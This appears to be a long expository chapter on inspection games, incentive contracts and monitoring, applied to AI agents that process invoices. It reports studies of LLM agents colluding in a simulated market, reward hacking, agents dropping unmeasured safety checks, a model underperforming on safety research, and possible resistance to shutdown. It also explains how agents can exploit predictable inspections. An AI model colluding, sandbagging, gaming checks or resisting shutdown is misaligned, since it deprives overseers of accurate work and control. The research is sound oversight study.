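2. If the clerk checks a share *p* of files, cheating earns an agent g − p × S on average. The agent is indifferent when this is zero, so p = g / S = 5 / 100 = 5%.

If the company doubles the sanction to 200, the rate of checking falls from 5% to 2.5%, but agents still cheat on 10% of files, because that share depends only on the clerk's costs and rewards. At first, agents comply more because the sanction is heavier. The clerk then finds fewer breaches and checks less, until cheating is worth the risk again. Tsebelis (1990) made this argument about criminals and the police in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*.

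Doubling the clerk's reward for finding a breach to 80 also has an odd effect. It halves cheating to 5% but leaves the rate of checking at 5%. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this a strategic incentive effect, in which each side's incentives change only the other side's behaviour.

People don't behave quite as game theory predicts. Rauhut and Junker had 196 people at the University of Leipzig play 30 rounds each of a game of theft and inspection. Half of them could steal from one another, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each of the others could pay 5 points to inspect one potential thief and earn 10 for catching a theft. The penalty for a caught thief was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the rest. Theory predicted that the heavier penalty would cut inspections from 83% to 20% and leave theft at 50%. Both fell, and theft responded more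 strongly than inspection. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment worked because people were not fully strategic. When the penalty was heavier, inspectors checked more often than theory predicted.

The paradox is also weaker in other models. Pradiptyo's *Does Punishment Matter?* (2007) rebuilt the game using empirical findings and concluded that the severity of punishment may affect offending. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes simulations of finite populations, in which chance fluctuations can permanently eliminate offending when the penalty is high.

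Tsebelis's conclusion is therefore too strong as a general law. But the inspectors in Leipzig did check less when penalties rose, so a company that doubles its penalties should make sure its clerks are still opening files.

### Committing to a rate of checks

The paradox arises because the checker is free to stop checking. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), the inspector can instead commit to a random schedule that the agent knows about. The best schedule uses the same rate of checks as the equilibrium, 5% in the invoice example, but the agent now complies every time. At exactly 5% the agent is indifferent between cheating and complying, so the company can check slightly more often to make sure it complies. Cheating falls from 10% to zero with about the same number of checks. A heavier sanction then lets the company check less while the agent still complies.

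The commitment is difficult to keep. Fifty checks a day at four minutes each take three hours and twenty minutes, and if they work, the clerks find no cheating month after month. A manager looking for savings may want to cut them. The company can make the commitment more credible by having software draw the sample and by giving clerks no choice about which files to open. Von Stengel imagines the inspector using a roulette wheel whose odds others can verify.

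Agents can also exploit a fixed number of inspections if they can count them. Suppose the company can make only one inspection in two days, and the agent can see when it happens. The agent gains 5 from an undetected breach and loses a net 95 from a detected one. Under von Stengel's formulas, the company should inspect on the first day with a probability of only 1 in 21. Otherwise it saves the inspection for the second day, when the agent knows it is coming and complies. If the company does inspect on the first day, the agent cheats on the second. More generally, the agent complies while inspections remain and cheats once they run out.

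If clerks work through a quota of 50 checks during the day, agents that notice the fiftieth check can infer that no more invoices will be checked that day. A company can avoid this by drawing the sample after the day's work is finished, or by giving every invoice its own 5% chance of a check.

Committing to a fixed rate of checks has a drawback, because circumstances change. *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* (2012) shows that an enforcer sometimes does better by waiting to see how much offending there is, then adjusting its effort. A company that sees a sudden run of odd approvals should check more than 5% of them. A sensible compromise is to commit to a minimum rate and stay free to exceed it.

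### Training an agent and its auditor together

Commitment solves only part of the clerk's problem, because a clerk can open the required files without reading them. Paying clerks for each breach they find gives them a reason to read only when agents misbehave, and it tempts them to report breaches that never happened. One remedy is to reward clerks for finding the planted errors that the company uses to measure their catch rate. If one file in ten contains a planted error and finding it earns the clerk 40, reading a file earns at least 4 on average, which covers the cost of the check even if every agent is honest.

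The same difficulty arises when the checker is an AI model. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, study a "solver" that does a task and an "auditor" that decides whether to challenge the result. They assume that ordinary training has given the solver some extra reward for misbehaving, for example by offering a persuasive answer that is wrong. The auditor earns a reward for catching misconduct, pays a cost for each audit and suffers a penalty for a false alarm. In equilibrium,

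share of good behaviour = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)

share of work audited = gain from misbehaving / (reward for passing − reward for failing an audit)

The second formula is the earlier g / S, with the sanction written as the difference between two rewards. The first comes from setting the auditor's expected gain from an audit equal to its expected loss. Suppose the auditor gains 10 for a catch, and loses 1 for every audit and another 2 for a false alarm. If the solver behaves well 75% of the time, an audit gains the auditor 25% × 10 = 2.5 on average and loses it 75% × 2 + 1 = 2.5, so the auditor has no reason to audit more or less. If false alarms carried no penalty, the solver would behave well 90% of the time in equilibrium, but this rate stays below 100% as long as auditing reduces the auditor's reward at all.

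The principal wants the solver to always behave well and the auditor to rarely audit. That combination isn't an equilibrium, because a solver that nobody audits starts misbehaving. However, Agarwal and colleagues point out that AI models change their behaviour gradually during training. Continually adjusting the rewards might therefore keep the two models close to that combination, even though they would not stay there under fixed rewards.

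The researchers tested this with two copies of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The solver wrote a program or declined to. The auditor then either passed the program or wrote a single test meant to make it fail, and the researchers ran the code to see which was right. They scored a correct program that the auditor passed at 1, a wrong program that it caught at 0.5, declining to answer at about 0.1, a false alarm at −0.3, and a wrong program that it passed at −1. After each round of training, a controller measured the results on held-out problems and chose the next set of rewards from eight options, favouring those that had worked well but still trying others.

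At the start, 61.9% of all the solver's responses were wrong programs, which the researchers call hallucinations. After 80 rounds the rates were:

| Training method | Wrong programs, as a share of all responses |
|---|---|
| Solver and auditor, shifting rewards | 28.6% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed detailed rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed right-or-wrong rewards | 60.8% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

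Shifting the rewards cut hallucinations by 52% compared with the best alternative, while adding an auditor under fixed rewards had almost no effect. The programs the solver submitted were also more often correct. On 400 problems from another coding benchmark, 84% of programs were wrong with fixed right-or-wrong rewards, compared with 57% with shifting rewards. But the solver declined so many of those problems that it solved fewer overall than the model trained on fixed rewards, and by the researchers' own scoring it did worse than the original, untrained model.

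The company could face the same trade-off, since an invoice agent that holds every doubtful bill makes few wrong payments but leaves the clerks with most of the work. Each method in the experiment had only one training run, so some of the difference could be luck, and programs are unusually easy to test. The results support the theory's warning that a fixed penalty can lose its effect as the auditor adapts, but they don't show that shifting rewards would work as well for tasks without a clear right answer.

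### Checking after a first signal

Random checks treat every file alike. A principal can often do a simple check first and inspect more closely only when the result justifies it. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies this approach in a market where the agent is the company supplying an AI model. A customer pays for answers from an expensive model but can't see which model produced them, so the supplier can save money by secretly using a cheaper one.

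In an adaptive contract, the customer announces in advance which first signals will lead to an inspection and how much it will pay after each result. The supplier then chooses a model. The contract has to make the expensive model the supplier's most profitable choice while keeping the total cost of payments and inspections as low as possible.

The researchers worked out such a contract from data on 805 questions and three OpenAI models. The first signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, which costs nothing to check. In an inspection, a person compared the answer with a reference answer, and an answer that beat the reference was worth $2 to the customer. The best contract inspected only the short answers. It paid $0.47 for a short answer that beat the reference and $0.03 for any long answer. These payments were enough to make the supplier use the best of the three models,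 and they left the customer with an average of $1.00 per answer, 14% more than the best contract that didn't adapt.

A second case used 500 software bugs and six OpenAI models. The customer first ran two tests and could then pay for eight more. When tests were cheap, the best contract had the customer run the eight extra tests after the work had passed both of the first two. As tests became more expensive, it was better to run the extra tests only after the work had failed both, and eventually not at all. These results were calculated from benchmark data, and no actual supplier responded to a contract.

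The invoice company could similarly inspect more often when a bill comes from a new supplier or falls just below the $50,000 limit for human approval. But it shouldn't leave any recognisable category unchecked, because the deterrence condition has to hold separately for each kind of file that agents can tell apart. If agents learn that clerks never open bills from long-standing suppliers, the probability of detection for those bills is zero, however closely the clerks check the rest. In Saig and colleagues' model, the AI supplier chooses only which AI model to run, so it has less room to exploit such gaps.

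### Fines in a simulated market

A separate question is whether AI agents respond to penalties while working, without retraining. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which competing firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two AI agents each ran a firm that could make two products. The firms could compete in both, or each could leave one product to the other firm and have a near-monopoly on the remaining one. The second arrangement is a form of collusion called market division.

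The agents couldn't communicate directly. Each saw up to 30 rounds of past prices, quantities and profits, kept notes for itself and had instructions to maximise long-run profit. The researchers compared three regimes:

- In the ungoverned regime, the agents had no rules about competition.
- In the "constitutional" regime, each agent's instructions prohibited collusion, market division and holding back output. They added that the agent's decisions might be monitored, but no penalty ever followed.
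- In the "institutional" regime, a program looked for signs of collusion in the public market data and applied published penalties.

The program, which didn't use a language model, looked for firms changing output together, suspiciously steady quantities, concentrated markets and firms specialising in one product. When it found evidence of collusion, it moved the firm up a ladder of penalties. The first step was a public warning that cost nothing. Next came fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of the firm's profit in a round, with a minimum of $200. The last step was suspension, during which the firm had to produce nothing for a period such as five rounds. A firm could also work its way back down, because two rounds of improved behaviour earned a credit that reduced its penalty. (Villages that manage shared land often use graduated sanctions of this kind.)

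The researchers designed the ladder of penalties around the deterrence condition, so that the chance of enforcement multiplied by the expected loss would at least equal the extra profit from colluding. Because the first step is only a warning, a false accusation does little harm. The later steps provide the threat meant to deter collusion.

The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each against a copy of itself and against each of the others. They ran each of these six pairings 15 times under each regime, for 90 runs per regime. They graded collusion from 0 to 4 by comparing concentration and specialisation with the levels that independent competition would produce.

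| | Ungoverned | Written prohibition | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion (grade 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion (grades 3 and 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Penalties lowered the average collusion grade in all six configurations. The written prohibition made no reliable difference. With it, the average grade fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for two copies of Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for two copies of GPT-5 Mini.

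The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. It turned down another 244 requests for suspension because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough. The threat of fines alone was not enough to deter the agents, which received almost five fines per run on average. These fines account for part of the fall in profit.

The result is good evidence that enforcement can work where an instruction alone fails, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the fines. In the institutional regime, each agent also received a notice every round with its current status and advice to spread production across both products. This feedback might have helped even without a fine, and a fourth regime with notices but no penalties would have shown how much. The program checked for concentration and specialisation, the same signs the researchers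 used to grade collusion, so agents may have learned to avoid them without competing harder in other ways. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might exploit fixed thresholds.

### Breaches that leave no trace

Every firm's output was public in the market experiment, an advantage many principals lack. When a breach leaves no evidence, the chance of detecting it is close to zero however many files the clerks open. Becker observes that people prefer cash to cheques for illegal deals because cash leaves no record, and suggests that growing illegal activity explains why Americans held more currency relative to their spending in 1965 than in 1929.

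For AI agents, the hardest breach to detect is often skipped work, such as never opening a delivery record. If a check reveals the breach only one time in 100, the penalty must be 100 times the gain to deter it, even when every file is checked. A supplier's switch to a cheaper model is also hard to detect from the answers alone, according to research cited by Saig and colleagues. Matched sets of tasks, like those OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra, can expose withheld effort, but they take far more work than a spot check.

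The better remedy is usually to create a trace. If the payment system records which documents an agent opened, a computer can easily compare that record with the approvals for all 1,000 invoices. The probability of detecting a common shortcut, approving an invoice without opening its documents, then rises from nearly zero to nearly one, although an agent can still open a document and ignore it.

### Gains too large for any sanction

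Suppose a dishonest supplier offers a human clerk $20,000 to approve a false bill. If the company checks 5% of files and always recognises a false bill, the deterrence condition requires a sanction of $400,000. If it checks every file but notices only 70% of false bills, it still needs a sanction of about $28,600. Few clerks could pay such a fine, and dismissal may cost them less than the bribe is worth. Employers can make dismissal more costly by paying above the going rate, but the supplier can also offer a larger bribe.

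Economists call this limit on what an agent can lose "limited liability". In Saig and colleagues' contracts, it means that the customer can withhold payment but never demand money from the supplier. They also show that a customer who can commit to random inspections and promise payments of any size can drive the expected cost of inspection towards zero by offering ever larger rewards after ever rarer inspections. They consider such contracts impractical because no real customer could afford the payments and suppliers would dislike the risk. Becker's combination of rare checks and enormous penalties is similarly impractical because no real agent could pay the penalties.

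Very heavy penalties also affect honest agents, who may hold back work or hide mistakes to avoid a false accusation. If a payment is large enough to tempt an agent whatever the penalty, the company should require a second person to approve it beforehand or give the agent no authority to make it.

### Agents to whom a sanction means nothing

An AI agent has no money of its own, so a penalty affects its behaviour only if something connects the penalty to what the agent does. In the market experiment, the instructions made that connection by telling each agent to maximise profit, which the fines reduced. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a fine would change the behaviour of an agent without that instruction, or of one that tends to cut corners for reasons unrelated to profit. Telling an invoice agent that it will lose 100 points may have some effect, because language models often respond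 to what they read, but the company would have to measure that effect before relying on it.

Training connects penalties to behaviour more directly. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentivised" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely, so their solver doesn't need to fear a penalty or even know about it. Such a penalty shapes future behaviour through many repetitions, and a company can apply it only if it can train the model. A company that rents a model from a supplier usually can't. Ending one agent's session and starting another with the same model doesn't change how the new agent behaves.

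The company can then direct the penalty at the supplier, which has money to lose. This gives the supplier a reason to provide a better model or test it more thoroughly, but the penalty still doesn't affect the agent's decision whether to open a delivery record. Random checks of such an agent still help the company estimate how often it cuts corners and let clerks repair the files they open, but they no longer protect the files that clerks don't open.

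## Pay, bonds and other stakes in the result

A principal can tie an agent's pay to what the work produces instead of inspecting how the agent works. An agent with a share in the result has a reason to do all the work well, including the parts nobody checks. But results also depend on luck, so a share exposes the agent to risk, and most people want extra pay for bearing risk.

### The best share

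Suppose the invoice company hires a buyer to negotiate prices with its suppliers. The company can't see how hard she bargains, only the monthly savings, which also rise and fall with market prices. It offers her a linear contract, meaning a fixed salary plus a constant share *b* of the savings.

Georgiadis derives the best share in *Module 4*, a set of lecture notes on moral hazard. Savings equal the buyer's effort *e* plus luck, and luck follows a bell curve with variance *v*. Effort costs her c × e² / 2, so each extra unit is harder than the one before. Her risk aversion is *r*.

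1. To the buyer, the contract is worth salary + b × e − c × e² / 2 − r × b² × v / 2. The last term is what she would give up to be rid of the risk.
2. One more unit of effort earns her b and costs her c × e, so she works until e = b / c.
3. She will turn the job down unless the salary makes up for her effort and risk. The company therefore ends up paying for both, and it gains most when b / c − b² / (2c) − r × b² × v / 2 is as large as possible. That happens at

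best share = 1 / (1 + r × c × v)

Suppose c and r are both 0.05 and luck has a standard deviation of 20, with amounts in thousands of dollars a month. Then v = 20² = 400, r × c × v = 1, and the best share is 50%.

| Buyer's share | Savings from effort | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
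| 75% | 15 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 3.75 |
| 100% | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The net gain is calculated before subtracting what the company must pay her to match what she could earn elsewhere. If the company could see her effort, it would pay her a flat wage for 20 units of effort and gain $10,000 a month. Because it can't see her effort, it loses half of that gain.

An agent that is indifferent to risk should pay the principal a fixed fee for the job and keep the whole result. A large AI supplier with thousands of customers is closer to being indifferent to risk than a single buyer is.

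The economist James Mirrlees showed that even in this model, a principal can do better than the linear contract. The principal pays a good wage unless the result is so bad that a diligent agent would almost never produce it, and then punishes severely. As Georgiadis points out, this contract depends on the exact distribution of luck, and agents can game thresholds. For example, an agent who reaches the month's threshold early has no reason to keep working.

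### What to measure

Suppose the company compares the buyer's savings with an index of market prices, and this halves the standard deviation of luck. The best share rises to 80%, and the net gain rises from $5,000 to $8,000 a month, so the index is worth up to $3,000 a month.

Holmström (1979) proved the general rule, called the informativeness principle, in *Moral hazard and observability*. An extra signal can improve a contract if and only if it gives information about the agent's action that the existing signals don't. One of his examples is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks. If the company can tell which part failed, it should pay him more when the failure was in a part he doesn't look after. His lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016) gives an example of a signal to ignore. If locking the door makes a burglary less likely but doesn't affect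 how much a burglar takes, the insurer should charge the same deductible for every burglary, because the size of the loss gives no information about whether the door was locked.

Even a noisy signal has some value if it takes no money or effort to collect, so casual supervision helps. The same holds for signals the principal collects at random or only after a bad result, which is the theoretical case for using spot checks in a contract. A record of which documents the invoice agents opened is informative even when every payment was correct.

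The principle gives no measure of how much a signal is worth, and real contracts often depart from it. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* gives the example of oil executives whose bonuses rise with the oil price, whether or not they have done well. Holmström agrees that such windfalls are often unjustified, but he warns against removing them completely. An executive whose pay doesn't depend on the oil price has less reason to consider it when investing, and people whose employer ranks them against their colleagues may stop helping one another.

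### Paying for what is measured

Those objections come from a later theory by Holmström and Paul Milgrom. Their *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) considers agents who divide their effort among several tasks. Suppose a clerk processes invoices, which the company can count, and investigates odd-looking suppliers, which it can't. Economists call the two tasks substitutes, meaning that effort on one makes effort on the other harder (*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, 2026). If an hour of either is equally tiring and only processing earns a bonus, the clerk will spend all her time on processing.

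The company therefore has to reward extra effort equally on both tasks. If it can't measure the investigations at all, the best contract may be a flat salary with no bonus. The company should then weaken the reward even for a task it measures perfectly, whereas the linear formula recommends a small share only for results that are themselves noisy. A flat salary requires a clerk who will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, and strong incentives can crowd out that goodwill. Alternatively, the company can give processing to one clerk, with a bonus, and investigations to another, on a salary.

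After 25 years of work on incentives, Holmström concludes that strong financial incentives inside firms can do a great deal of harm. He cites the Wells Fargo scandal, in which strong bonuses led managers at the bank to sell phony accounts. According to MIT Sloan, he suggests that weak incentives or none might be best for tasks that are hard to measure.

AI developers have the same problem with the scores they use in training. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) treats reward hacking, the pursuit of a score at the expense of its purpose, as a case of Holmström and Milgrom's result. Zhong and colleagues' ImpossibleBench (2025) tests for reward hacking much as Vaid did. According to *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), coding agents can pass all its tests only by breaking a rule.

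An agent can also drop the unmeasured work without breaking any rule. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) reports an example from a game for two AI agents. Each agent must choose from a set of options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, by giving up a reward and paying a fee, and it can then post a warning. Malenfant had Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 revise its own instructions over many rounds to raise the score. The pair's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the share of agents that paid the fee to check fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The unsafe option had always been the one with the highest advertised value, so the agents could avoid it without checking. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke this pattern and to zero when the pattern was reversed.

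An invoice agent could similarly learn that bad bills tend to come from new suppliers, and so hold those bills and stop opening delivery records. It would look accurate until a long-standing supplier began to cheat. Malenfant's remedy is to train agents on pairs of games that look identical but hide the danger in different places, so that no guess works in both. Muse Spark and Claude Opus 4.8 then kept looking and warning even when the pattern changed. The company could likewise train its agent on pairs of test invoices that differ only in the delivery record.

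### Having something to lose

A stake can also be something the agent already has and could lose. In *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (1984), Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz explained that an employer might pay more than it needs to so that workers have more to lose if they are fired. Economists call such pay an efficiency wage.

Suppose slacking is worth $500 a month to a clerk, and the company has a 5% chance each month of noticing and dismissing her. She will work only if losing the job would cost her at least $500 / 5%, or $10,000. If a clerk who works normally stays about 50 months, paying her $200 a month more than she would otherwise accept gives her that much to lose. If the company halves its checks and the chance of detection falls to 2.5%, it must pay her $400 a month extra instead. Halving the checks therefore saves money only if it cuts the cost of checking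 by more than $200 a month per clerk.

The premium is an agency rent. Unemployed clerks can't drive it down by offering to work for less, because the employer knows that a clerk on the lower wage would slack. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, every employer pays the premium, wages stay too high for everyone to find work, and the resulting unemployment makes dismissal costly.

A forfeitable bond can deter slacking without a wage premium. The clerk deposits, say, $10,000 and loses it if the company catches her slacking. Few clerks have that much to deposit, though. An employer that keeps forfeited bonds also has a reason to invent breaches, so a third party should hold the money and judge any claim.

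Bonds are more practical for firms. Suppose an AI supplier could save $2,000 a month by secretly running a cheaper model, and its customer has a 10% chance each month of noticing. A bond of $20,000 is enough to deter this, because a 10% chance of losing it offsets the $2,000 saved.

### What an AI agent can lose

That bond belongs to the supplier, but much of the economic writing on AI agents treats the supplier and the agent as one. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) models an AI agent as maximising the user's payment minus the cost of doing the task, and acknowledges that this partly conflates agents with their providers. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) similarly gives the agent a share of the task's value and lets it choose a model and how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) to spend on reasoning. The agent spends no tokens on reasoning if its share is below a certain level.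 For example, if the first thousand tokens cost one cent and add ten cents to the expected value of the answer, an agent with a share under 10% would lose money on them, and later tokens add even less value.

This describes a supplier reasonably well, since the supplier decides which AI model to run and how much computing to allow. The law may also make an operator pay for harm. But paying or fining the supplier doesn't give the invoice agent itself a stake in the result, since the agent usually keeps nothing when its session ends.

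An agent that runs for months with its own memory and accounts could have more at stake. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, proposes giving such agents something like an employment contract. Work verified as good would earn an agent a larger computing budget and wider permissions, and failures would reduce both. A sentence promising a reward meets none of Su's three conditions for a real incentive, which are that the principal can set it and the agent can see it before acting, that it depends on verified results, and that it changes what the agent can do or receive.

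### Do AI agents respond to incentives?

Su, the chief AI scientist at the carmaker Geely, mainly proposes a design. Most of the figures come from a simulation in which equations make the agents respond to incentives, so it can't show that real agents do. Even in the simulation, the parts of the design most like employment had little effect. The full system produced 16.67 units of value per unit of cost. This changed by only 0.1% when agents no longer gained value from staying in their post, but fell to 3.56 when each task was no longer matched to a suitable model and budget.

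Su also ran a small experiment with real models on 60 office tasks under four conditions. Telling the agent that its bonus and continued employment depended on success made no detectable difference. It completed 86.7% of the tasks, compared with 90% under neutral instructions. Sending the valuable tasks to a stronger model, with more tokens and a second attempt after a failure, raised success at scheduling meetings from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the overall cost. Su presents this as evidence that allocating resources improves performance when verbal incentives don't. But the agents had done nothing to earn the extra resources, so the result shows the benefit of a better model and doesn't test the employment contract.

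Larger studies also show that promises of money do little. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros. The models averaged 68.1% accuracy when told there was no pay and 68.6% when promised $0.50 per correct answer. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, offered five older models tips of up to a trillion dollars and threatened to punch them or report them to HR. Neither approach meaningfully changed overall accuracy on difficult science and engineering questions, although accuracy on individual questions rose by as much as 36 percentage points or fell by as much as 35.

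Belotti and colleagues show that a promised bonus doesn't make a language model more capable. They go too far in concluding that models have no effort to adjust because each always works as hard as its design allows. They had set the models that could vary their reasoning to high effort, and OpenAI has since found GPT-6 Astra doing less on safety research than it could. The tasks in Belotti's study also had one right answer and offered nothing to gain from a wrong one, so the results don't show what a model does when its own payoff conflicts with someone else's interest.

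Malenfant's game does test that. In one version, the second agent followed a script, and paying to look guaranteed that the pair succeeded. Looking cost an agent a certain reward of 0.35 plus the fee, while success was worth 1 in total. It was therefore in the agent's own interest to look only if

its share of the success > 0.35 + fee

With a fee of 0.10, for example, the share had to exceed 45%. Several models switched almost exactly where the formula predicts:

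| Model | Looked when it lost 0.05 by looking | Looked when it gained 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5 mostly ignored its own payoff, and looked in 97.9% of the cases where looking left it worse off. It understood the payoffs, and in its written reasoning it sometimes gave the other agent's safety as its reason. But in the full game, where both agents were AI models, Fable responded strongly to the fee for looking. It looked 55.6% of the time when looking was free and 5.6% of the time when the fee was 0.15. A model's response to incentives in one setting is therefore a poor guide to its response in another.

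The payoffs in this game were part of the task, as profit was in the market experiment with fines, so an agent that follows them may just be doing the task as it interprets it. A promised bonus probably won't make the company's invoice agents more accurate, but a stated score can change which of two actions they choose. Some models will follow the score even where it leaves out something the company cares about.

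### The dispute over agency rents

If AI agents do respond to rewards, they might collect agency rents. Economists and writers on AI risk disagree about how much that matters. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has described a future in which AI systems pursue imperfect measures of what people want, and some of them seek influence for its own sake. The economist Robin Hanson took this to mean that rents would grow until people were worse off for having delegated. He argued that anyone who expects this must explain why AI would differ so radically from the many agency relationships economists have studied.

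Carlier and Davidson reviewed the economic literature in 2020 and concluded that it couldn't settle the question. Christiano told them that his scenario requires only rents of ordinary size. In that scenario, the harm comes later, when AI systems use the wealth and influence they have accumulated. Agency models measure the size of a rent but don't predict how the agent will spend it.

Nearly all agency models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. This rules out the accidents that Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky have warned of, in which an AI system does something catastrophic that its principal never thought of. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that courts will enforce the contract, but courts might be unable to do so against a very powerful AI system.

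Hanson replied that human principals are often unaware of what their agents could do, and that economists would have had good reason to extend models that ignore this if those models had failed to explain real cases. Carlier and Davidson answered that such extensions exist but offer little insight, because their conclusions follow almost directly from their assumptions. Hanson pointed out that this is also true of supply and demand, which is still useful. He is right that simple models can be useful, but the main dispute about accidents is over how likely a principal is to overlook an action, and a model that assumes an overlooked action can't be used to estimate that.

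Another reader, Wei Dai, asked why imperfect monitoring should produce rents at all, since competing agents would accept less and less until no rent remained. Carlier and Davidson then weakened their claim that AI agents will get some rents, saying only that agents could.

Whether the agent earns a rent, meaning more than it takes to make the job worth accepting, depends on how much the agent can afford to pay or lose. The buyer with the linear contract earns no rent, because the company can lower her fixed salary until the job is only just worth taking. The gold miner's bonus of $100 costs the owner about $67 on average. If $33 would compensate the miner for the extra effort, the other $33 or so is a rent. The owner could recover it by charging the miner for the job in advance, but not if the miner has no money. Hiring a rival who offers to work for a smaller bonus wouldn't help, because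 the smaller bonus wouldn't be enough to make the rival dig.

An AI agent that responds to rewards but owns nothing is in the miner's position. At present the supplier collects any rent, because the agent can't keep it. Su proposes giving agents lasting budgets and permissions, which could let them keep some. Su warns that an agent for which continued operation is valuable also has something to lose from being shut down, and that a capable one might learn to resist. Su therefore wants resets to stay easy and explicit. An invoice agent doesn't need to keep anything once the day's files are closed, so the company has little reason to give it such a stake.

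## How being watched changes effort

Spot checks and performance pay change what an agent stands to gain or lose. In the models behind them, supervision does not affect the agent's own willingness to work. Many management researchers reject this assumption for people. They argue that a clerk who feels watched may stop doing the good work she used to do unasked, so the company pays for the checks and gets less effort. Economists have also identified a drawback of control that does not depend on hurt feelings. An agent who expects her boss to overrule her has less reason to find things out.

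### Theory X, Theory Y and stewardship

Douglas McGregor, a professor of management at MIT, gave this dispute its best-known labels in *The Human Side of Enterprise* (1960). Managers who hold Theory X believe that the average person dislikes work, avoids responsibility and needs direction and threats. Under Theory Y, work comes as naturally as play or rest, and people direct themselves towards goals they are committed to. McGregor thought that Theory X managers could always find evidence for their view, because people with no say in their work do tend to become passive, and the managers mistake this effect of their own methods for human nature.

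Lloyd Strickland's *Surveillance and Trust* (1958) tested how monitoring affects the person doing it. Each participant supervised two subordinates and was made to inspect one far more often than the other. Both subordinates produced the same amount. When the supervisors could later choose whom to inspect, they kept inspecting the same one more often, apparently because they credited his output to the inspections. They had had little chance to see how he worked when he wasn't being inspected.

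Davis, Schoorman and Donaldson developed the argument into a rival to agency theory in *Toward a Stewardship Theory of Management* (1997). A steward is a manager who gets more satisfaction from serving the organisation than from serving herself. They argue that controls designed to stop cheating lower a steward's motivation, and that she performs best with wide discretion.

Davis and colleagues treat the relationship between principal and manager as a choice that both sides make. If both expect self-interest, controls limit the losses. If both choose stewardship, the organisation performs at its best. A principal who trusts a self-interested manager gets exploited, while one who controls a steward frustrates her and may push her into acting in her own interest. Trust can therefore turn out better or worse than control, so a cautious principal will tend to choose control even where most managers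 would have made good stewards.

### Ghoshal and Moran against Williamson

The dispute was fiercest over Oliver Williamson's transaction cost economics, which explains why firms do some work themselves and buy the rest. Williamson assumed that people may be opportunistic, which he defined as "self-interest seeking with guile", meaning they may lie or break promises as well as bargain hard. Firms exist partly because a boss can monitor and give orders where a contract would leave too much room for cheating.

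In *Bad for Practice* (1996), Sumantra Ghoshal and Peter Moran argued that this theory does harm when managers believe it. They distinguished opportunistic behaviour from the attitude behind it. Surveillance can suppress the behaviour, but employees also take it as a sign that the firm distrusts them, which weakens their attachment to the firm and makes them more willing to cheat when nobody is looking. The firm then sees more cheating, adds surveillance and weakens their attachment further. Ghoshal and Moran expected the harm to be greatest in work that is hard to specify or measure, where the firm depends most on goodwill.

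Williamson replied in *Economic Organization: The Case for Candor* (1996) that his theory had only ever assumed that some people cheat some of the time and that a principal can't reliably tell beforehand who they are. He also expected far-sighted people to anticipate the side effects of control and design around them. If surveillance breeds resentment, that is one more drawback to weigh against its benefits.

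Williamson argues more broadly that safeguards often help the party who gives them. Suppose a software supplier must spend $50,000 connecting its system to the invoice company's ledger, work that is useless to any other customer. If the supplier sees a 20% chance that the company will back out before paying for it, it has to add about $10,000 to its price. A company that intends to stay can avoid that charge by offering a $50,000 cancellation fee. In *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization* (1993), Williamson argued that people should call this calculated risk and keep the word "trust" for family, friends and lovers.

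His reply answers Ghoshal and Moran's point in principle, but it requires someone to know how large the side effects are. Managers who credit good conduct to their own inspections, as Strickland's supervisors did, will underestimate those effects. Both sides also tend to treat trust and safeguards as alternatives. Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025), in *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, varied both in an experiment and found that trust can matter more when enforcement is strong. They argue that enforcement can make honest dealing sustainable without guaranteeing it, so whether it happens depends on what people believe about one another.

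### The hidden costs of control

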